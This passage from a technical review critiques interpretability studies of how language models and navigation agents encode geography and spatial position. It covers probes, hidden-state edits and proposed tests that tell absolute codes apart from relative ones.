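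Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on two neural language models and on embeddings they trained on Wikipedia. The results were clearest for time. The association between two months or two years fell roughly exponentially with the interval between them, and the components of the Wikipedia embeddings closely followed the predicted waves. Years near the two world wars deviated slightly, probably because so many articles discuss those years together.

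The researchers tested geography using the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the components that would result if association fell exponentially with distance, then compared them with the components from the three models. In each model, the leading components varied slowly across the country, as predicted. But the researchers chose the formula's two constants by eye and compared the maps visually. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, they also left out the first component because it responded to states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York. The results are therefore good evidence that the leading components vary slowly across the country, but only weak evidence for the exact formula.

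Word associations can preserve a map of places even if the place names never occur together. The researchers deleted all the associations between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Associations with other words also reflect that order, since "ski" occurs more often near winter months and "beach" near summer ones. In a smaller test, a few such seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. The researchers expect geography to work similarly. If so, deleting every sentence that names two cities would leave most of the map intact, and would therefore be a poor control for word associations.

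Real places probably satisfy the symmetry assumption only roughly. Two towns on opposite sides of a border can be closer together than two towns in the same country, yet have less vocabulary in common. Barenholtz's country averages worked well, which suggests that national borders matter a great deal for the world dataset. Borders between US states should matter less, because the states mostly share a language and national institutions.

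A map with a statistical origin can still be useful to the model, and Karkada and colleagues argue that language models use this kind of geometry in their computations. Their theory covers only static embeddings, whereas language models can use context. In the static embeddings, for example, the other meaning of "May" kept the word out of its proper place in the circle of months. Given the prompt "The month of the year is May", Gemma 2 gradually moved the word towards that place.

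### Changing a place's encoded location

Several studies have changed hidden states to test whether models use their geographic directions. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They set one such neuron in Llama-2-7B to zero and identified which predictions on Wikipedia text worsened most. One of the largest declines came at the word "Europe", in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there. This shows that the neuron can affect geographic predictions. But the researchers listed only the ten largest declines for each neuron, and a neuron that responds to European places need not represent coordinates.

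In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited hidden states in GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They repeatedly adjusted the state for a city so that a probe's predicted location moved towards or away from the true one, then asked the model to name the city's country. The model's accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points when the prediction moved towards the true location, and fell to nearly zero when it moved away.

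Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better location information could not help much. The two edits may also have differed greatly in size. If a probe minimises squared error, as some of theirs did, steps get smaller as they approach the true location and larger as they move away from it. Eighty steps away could therefore have damaged the hidden state in ways largely unrelated to geography. A fair control would change the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction.

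They also tried a more specific edit, changing the state for Tokyo to match the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier they had trained to predict the country from GPT-Neo's last layer then scored Argentina and Brazil higher and Japan and China lower, as expected, but the changes were too small to alter its answer. The similar edit to the Manhattan navigator, by contrast, nearly always changed its move to suit the new location.

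In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for numbers such as a place's longitude or a person's year of birth. They used partial least squares to find directions in the hidden states that predicted the model's own answers, then added different amounts of each direction to the hidden states. The strength of the edit had a rank correlation with the model's answer of 0.55 for longitude and 0.84 for birth year. Longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the Pacific, which may explain part of the difference.

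These edits had large side effects. Across the properties tested, the average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties may share a general direction from small to large numbers in the smaller model. An edit to "longitude" could then make the model output a larger number without changing the place's position on any internal map. Asking the edited model for the country, the time zone or the nearest large city would help show whether the edit changed the represented location or only the number.

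### Evidence from newer models

The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, and larger or newer models may contain more detailed maps. *GPSBench* (2026) tested 14 models, most of them newer than Llama-2, by giving them coordinates and asking for the place. The table shows accuracy for four of them.

| Model | Correct city | Correct province | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 72.9% | 96.5% |
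| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 61.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.9% | 61.2% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 26.4% | 59.4% |

This decline resembles the coarse sorting in Llama-2's hidden states, but some decline is inevitable because there are far more cities than countries to choose from. The high province scores show that the better models can identify more than the country. The test measured only answers, so it cannot show whether the models relied on memorised coordinates or an internal map.

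Models can also state coordinates much more precisely than the probes on Llama-2 suggest. In *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash repeatedly estimated the coordinates of one landmark, with typical errors of about 270 and 320 metres. One landmark is weak evidence about places in general, and the models may have memorised its coordinates as a string of digits. Still, the result shows that a linear probe's error of hundreds of kilometres is not a limit on how much information a language model can hold about a location.

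In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate memory from a more general grasp of space. They asked three models to describe the surroundings of coordinates in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored lower than descriptions picked at random from the listings, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly higher. The scores measured similarity to the listings' wording, so the models may have lost points for writing in a different style even when they knew the area.

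The researchers then trained the models on listings from some parts of each city and tested them on parts they had left out. Writing coordinates as text worked best for recalling descriptions from the training data. Supplying each location as a vector designed to vary continuously across space worked better for unseen areas.

Chu and colleagues also found signs that the hidden states had become spatially organised. For the models that received continuous vectors, this is weak evidence of a learned map, because nearby places already had similar inputs. The better descriptions of unseen areas are more informative, because they show that the models could use the spatial information they received. Researchers could find out how much of the organisation came from training by running the same probes on the input vectors alone and on an untrained copy of the network.

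## Comparing decoders of absolute and relative position

Researchers can test whether a network uses an absolute or a relative frame by fitting a decoder for each kind of position to the same hidden states and comparing the scores. The comparison is unfair if one target is easier to predict, or if training rewarded the network for encoding one of them. A study of foraging agents that made this comparison has both problems. Studies of two-agent tracking and of scenes described in text have mostly tested one frame at a time.

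### Foraging agents trained to output their position

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their agents in ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96×96 grid. An agent sees only the 9×11 squares around it and must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Every episode has a new layout. Trained agents explored in widening loops and later took direct routes back to food patches, which suggests they retained some information about where the patches were.

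The researchers fitted linear decoders to the agents' hidden states using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. A decoder for position relative to the start beat its baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, but a decoder for egocentric coordinates did no better than chance. They concluded that the agents encode allocentric position and that this supports memory and planning.

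During training, each agent had to output its position relative to the start at every step, as well as choose actions, using the same hidden state that the decoders later read. When the researchers left this position target out of training, decoding of past and future positions fell to chance. They had also chosen the target's weight partly for how well the agents then encoded position. The decoding result therefore mostly confirms that the training target worked, and it is not evidence that foraging alone produces a code for position.

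Agents trained without the position target still moved in much the same way and performed worse only in large arenas. Encoding position probably helps over long distances, but the agents could do much of the task without encoding it in a form that a linear decoder can find.

The egocentric code had no training target of its own. A fairer test would train one group of agents to output the way back to the start in compass coordinates, a second to output it as distances ahead and to the right, and a third without either target. Researchers could then fit both decoders to all three groups.

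### Targets of unequal difficulty

The egocentric target was probably also harder to predict. The paper gives no formula for it, and describes it variously as position relative to body orientation, position relative to the agent, and egocentric distance. An agent's current position relative to itself is always zero, so the target was presumably the displacement from its current position to a past or future one. A decoder needs information about where the agent will go to predict a future displacement, whereas knowing where the agent is now already helps a great deal in predicting its future position relative to the start.

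Suppose a network stores only the agent's current position, and let ρ be the correlation between that position and the agent's position some steps later. If position has the same variance at both times, a linear decoder of the later position has R² = ρ², and a linear decoder of the displacement between the two positions has R² = (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.9, these are 0.81 and 0.05. The first decoder would seem to show that the network plans ahead, although it contains no plan, and the second would be close to chance.

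Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the decoders' errors with a baseline derived from the agent's average displacement, which makes the test stricter. But if this baseline is the typical distance covered in the interval, a decoder could beat it without any information about the route by guessing a point between the agent's current position and the centre of the arena. If the correlation between current and future positions is ρ = 0.5, the best such guess is halfway to the centre, and its typical error is 13% below the baseline. Above-chance decoding of future positions is therefore weak evidence of planning.

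If the egocentric target also turned with the agent's body, its coordinates would be products of displacement and heading, which would be a further problem for a linear decoder. The researchers do not list heading among the recorded variables, so it is unclear how the target accounted for orientation.

The game also favours a compass-based code, because the grid has the same orientation in every arena. If "up" always means north, a network can track its position by adding up its moves without having to rotate them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think this fixed orientation is probably why a single decoder worked across many arenas.

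The agents also always started at the centre, so the decoders cannot distinguish position in the arena from position relative to the start. Turning the view with the agent and replacing compass moves with "forward", "turn left" and "turn right" would show how much the spatial code depends on the fixed orientation.

### How tasks and actions shape the code

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric*, varied both the task and the available actions. Their simulated agents navigated a square room with coloured walls using first-person images. The network had no memory and passed each image through several vision layers to a layer of 50 units, which fed the action outputs.

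In the "guidance" task, the goal was unmarked and stayed in one place. In the "aiming" task, a red cylinder marked the goal, and both moved every ten trials. Agents had compass-based actions (move or face in one of six fixed directions), body-based actions (move forward or turn 60° left or right), or both. Those with both came to prefer compass-based actions for guidance and body-based actions for aiming.

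The researchers then trained agents with only one set of actions and mapped each unit's activity across the room at six headings. They called a unit place-like if it was active in one small area that did not move when the heading changed, and an egocentric vector unit if its active area stayed at a fixed distance and direction relative to the agent's heading.

| Task | Actions | Units that emerged |
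|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Compass-based | Place-like units |
| Guidance | Body-based | No place-like units, and vector units did not persist |
| Aiming | Compass-based | Few place-like units, and far fewer vector units than with body-based actions |
| Aiming | Body-based | Mostly egocentric vector units |

Neither the task nor the actions alone determined the code. Part of the pattern may come from the choice of layer, because the 50 units connect directly to the action outputs. The value of moving north depends on the agent's position but not its heading, so units that ignore heading are useful for computing it. The value of turning left depends on where the goal is relative to the agent's body. The codes in earlier layers might differ less between conditions.

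Adding noise to the units tested whether the agents used them. In the guidance task with compass-based actions, noise in place-like units reduced success the most. In the aiming task, noise in a single unit of any type greatly reduced success, so the vector units mattered, but no more than the others.

Agents could learn either task with either set of actions, so success alone does not show which spatial frame they used. The differences were clearer when the researchers trained agents on 80% of the starting points and tested them on the rest. In the guidance task, agents with body-based actions did worse on the new starting points, especially in larger rooms.

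In ForageWorld, as in the guidance task, agents return to places that they cannot see from a distance. Decoders could not recover the position of ForageWorld agents trained without the extra target, whereas place-like units emerged in the coloured room without such a target. A likely reason is that the coloured walls reveal the agent's location in almost every image, while a ForageWorld agent often has to keep track of its moves.

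### Location in the images themselves

If images differ from place to place, a network can encode location without learning to navigate. The coloured room was 2.75 metres wide, so moving 10 centimetres sideways from its centre changes the direction of a point on the wall ahead by about 4°. The images were 48 pixels wide and covered 240°, or 5° per pixel if the pixels divide the view evenly. The point would therefore shift by almost a pixel. A network that retains even coarse information about the image thus also retains some about location.

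A 60° turn shifts the image by 12 pixels, so two views from the same place can differ much more than two views from neighbouring places. A unit that responds to one place at all six headings must combine very different images, so Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's place-like units are better evidence of learning than a high score for decoding location at a single heading would be.

Tuned units can also appear without any spatial task. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like responses in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks, as well as in networks that navigated by vision.

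A good baseline for a visual navigator is a network trained only to recognise objects. Researchers can show it the same images, fit the same decoders and classify its units by the same rules. It is a stricter baseline than an untrained network because it has learned useful visual features. If it scores as high as the navigator, the location code does not depend on navigation training.

### Two agents tracked at once

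With two moving agents, the position of one relative to the other does not depend on a goal or a starting point. Redman and colleagues reported evidence for a relative code in their two-agent networks, but they got it by mapping and removing single units, not by comparing decoders of absolute and relative position.

In one control experiment, they removed one agent and mapped the units' activity against the position of the other. The maps barely changed, although the displacement between two agents is undefined when there is only one. This suggests that the units also encode absolute position, unless the network treats the missing agent as if it stood at a fixed place, in which case the two codes would be indistinguishable.

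Tests of the networks on the task they weren't trained on also suggest an absolute code. Without further training, the two-agent networks tracked a single agent with an error below 10 centimetres. Networks trained on one agent had an error of about a metre when tracking two. A network that stored only the displacement between two agents could not locate a single agent in the room, so the two-agent networks must also encode absolute position, as expected from their training target.

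Redman and colleagues also looked for grid patterns in relative coordinates and found none, so the networks do not simply reuse the single-agent code in a moving frame. To separate the codes further, researchers could place the two agents at the same displacement in many parts of the room. A unit with a purely relative code would respond equally at all of these locations, apart from noise.

### Spatial relations described in text

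In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." Linear probes identified almost perfectly which of six relations each sentence described. But each sentence contains the relation word, so a probe could succeed by detecting that word.

The arrangement of the relations is more informative. After projection onto three principal components, the vectors for opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96 at layer 24 before projection and nearly 1 after it, while "in front" and "behind" scored only 0.11 before and 0.995 after. Six unrelated vectors would be unlikely to form three such pairs, so the structure is probably real, but it is a small part of the "in front" and "behind" vectors.

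They also added the vector for a spatial relation to the model's hidden state and asked where the object was. The model named that relation in 74% of 600 cases. The rate was 100% for above, below and left, 79% for right, 62% for in front and 5% for behind. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the word for the relation, so a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would have passed. A question whose answer doesn't name the relation, such as which object a falling drop of water would hit first, would be a better test of a spatial code.

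The sentences only place objects relative to one another, so there was no absolute position to decode. The plot for the second object was roughly a mirror image of the plot for the first, which hints that the model codes each object's position relative to the other. If the model used the second object as a fixed origin, that object would stay in the same place whatever the relation. However, the mirroring could also come from a grammatical signal for which object is the subject.

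An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, probed language models for relative vectors and absolute coordinates in separate tasks. In the relative task, the model read statements such as "A is left of B" and had to work out how two objects were related. In the absolute task, it followed commands that moved, rotated or scaled a position. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on English texts, the best R² was 0.37 for relative vectors. For absolute coordinates, the paper reports 0.40 in its table but about 0.25 in its text.

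These scores do not show whether the model encodes absolute or relative position more strongly, because the texts and the range of coordinates differed between the tasks. The first task also always places the first object at the origin, so the vector from the first object to the last is identical to the last object's absolute position. If the text gave the first object varying coordinates, such as "A is at (4, 7)", researchers could probe for both targets in the same hidden states.

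In the command task, replacing hidden states at layers 14 to 18 with those for a different position shifted the model's answers towards that position. The model therefore uses some of this information, whether it is absolute or relative. In a third task, the model had to track a heading through a series of turns. Probes recovered almost nothing about the heading, but the model was right only 28% of the time, which is near chance. The probes' failure is therefore weak evidence about how a model that can track its heading would represent it.

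*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probed the same tokens for a map and for distance to the goal. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as text. On 11×11 grids, a non-linear probe identified 76% of cells correctly and a linear probe only 39%. The researchers concluded that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

The linear probe's design makes that conclusion unreliable. Each probe received the hidden state and the coordinates of one cell, and had to classify that cell as the agent, the goal, a wall and so on. A linear probe can only add a contribution from the hidden state to one from the coordinates. Its odds of "agent" over "open square" therefore rise in the same direction across every grid and always peak at the same corner. The probe would fail to locate the agent even if two numbers in the hidden state were the agent's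 exact coordinates. A linear regression that predicts those coordinates from the hidden state alone would be a proper test.

Linear probes predicted the length of the shortest path to the goal better than non-linear ones did. Their R² was 0.42 before the model wrote out its reasoning and 0.47 afterwards, compared with 0.40 and 0.36 for the non-linear probes. Path length is relative, but it has no direction and depends on the walls. Larger grids also tend to have longer paths, so grid size alone could account for part of these scores if they pool grids of different sizes. Comparing the scores with the map's accuracy therefore cannot settle whether the model uses an absolute or a relative frame.

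The contrast in Othello-GPT between "black/white" and "mine/yours" is much clearer, because both sets of linear probes read the same hidden states.

### Moving the reference point

Othello also allows a more decisive test. A researcher can train a linear probe to tell black from white using only positions where black is to move. If the network stores "mine" and "yours", the probe will still work on these positions, because "mine" always means black. But the same probe should get nearly every colour wrong when white is to move. Such a consistent reversal is hard to explain without a relative code, whereas a low score can have many causes.

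A spatial version has three steps:

1. Record hidden states with the goal, the starting point and the heading fixed, and fit a linear decoder for the agent's position. The decoder can succeed with any of the codes below, because while the references stay fixed they differ only by a constant, a sign or a fixed rotation.
2. Move one reference and record new hidden states at the same positions. Do not refit the decoder.
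3. Measure the direction and size of the decoder's errors.

The table gives the position that the old decoder should output if the network uses only one code.

| Code in the network | Goal moves 4 squares east | Start moves 4 squares east | Agent turns from north to east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Position relative to the goal | 4 squares too far west | Correct | Correct |
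| Position relative to the start | Correct | 4 squares too far west | Correct |
| Egocentric position of the goal | 4 squares too far west | Correct | Rotated 90° anticlockwise around the goal |

Suppose an agent is two squares west of its goal. When it faces north, an egocentric code represents the goal as two squares to the right, and the decoder learns to map "right" to "east" and "ahead" to "north". After the agent turns to face east, the code represents the goal as two squares ahead, so the decoder places the agent two squares south of the goal.

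A network may also mix codes. Suppose it stores absolute position with gain α and position relative to the goal with gain β, on perpendicular axes and without noise. While the goal stays fixed, many decoders fit equally well, and ridge regression with a very small penalty finds the one with the smallest weights. If the goal then moves by D, this decoder's output shifts by Dβ²/(α² + β²) in the opposite direction. With equal gains, moving the goal four squares east would shift the decoded position two squares west. The size of the shift can indicate how strongly the network uses each code.

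Moving the reference by several distances makes the result more reliable. The decoder's error should grow in proportion to the distance if the code is purely relative, and should show no systematic change if it is absolute. If the errors grow without a consistent direction, the new conditions may be too unlike those the network was trained on. Fitting a second decoder to the new recordings can show whether they still contain the agent's position.

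The absence of a shift is ambiguous if the network has no information about the move. An agent that has not yet seen its goal's new location could still encode its displacement from the old location, so the researcher should wait until the agent's route changes before testing the decoder.

### Editing the decoded position

The matching intervention leaves the environment unchanged and edits the hidden state along the decoder's directions, so that the decoded position moves two squares east. If there is only one goal, the agent should act as if it were two squares farther east whether the code is absolute or goal-relative. Adding a second goal can distinguish the two codes. Editing an absolute code should change the agent's routes to both goals and its response to nearby walls, whereas editing a code for the agent's displacement from one goal should change only the route to that goal.

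Testing the agent at different headings distinguishes an egocentric code from an absolute code or a relative code with compass axes. If the code is egocentric, an edit that moves the goal to the agent's right should send a north-facing agent east and an east-facing agent south. With either of the other codes, the same edit should push the agent in the same compass direction whichever way it faces. A fair control is an edit of the same size along a direction in which hidden states vary as much between positions but which does not predict location.

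In the study of GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers replaced hidden states with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but replacing them at all layers did. The single-layer failures are hard to interpret because other layers or tokens may still hold the original information. Editing every layer at the tokens that describe the grid largely amounts to giving the model the other grid, so the success of that edit does not show whether the model codes position as absolute or relative.

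### Experiments that contain parts of the test

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng came close to a moved-reference test with single units. In the aiming task, they kept the agent at the centre of the room, moved the cylinder through a 25×25 grid of locations, and repeated this with the agent facing six different headings. A unit that codes the agent's absolute position should not respond to these changes, while a unit that codes the goal egocentrically should respond to the cylinder, and its preferred cylinder location should rotate with the agent's heading. They used the recordings to describe individual units, but applying one fixed decoder to the layer's activity under the same changes would test the whole layer.

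In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (2025), Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues had agents enter a T-shaped maze from the north or the south, which changed the start and the heading together. Under the allocentric rule, the reward stayed in the same place, and under the egocentric rule, it was always to the agent's right. An agent that always turned right would succeed in three of the four combinations of rule and start, so even a fairly high success rate would not show that it had learned both rules.

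The principal components of the recurrent agents' activity had a similar structure whether the agents started in the north or the south. An absolute code should separate the two entrance arms, because they are different places. A code for distance travelled from the start would make them overlap, as would a count of steps. The researchers did not report testing a decoder fitted to one start on data from the other. If a decoder fitted to northern starts placed agents from the south in the northern arm, that would be evidence against an absolute code. Making agents wait for different lengths of time before they set off would then distinguish a distance code from a step count.

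Beckmann and colleagues' work on the Manhattan navigator is the closest match to the proposed intervention, since they edited the navigator's absolute and relative codes separately and each edit changed its moves as predicted.
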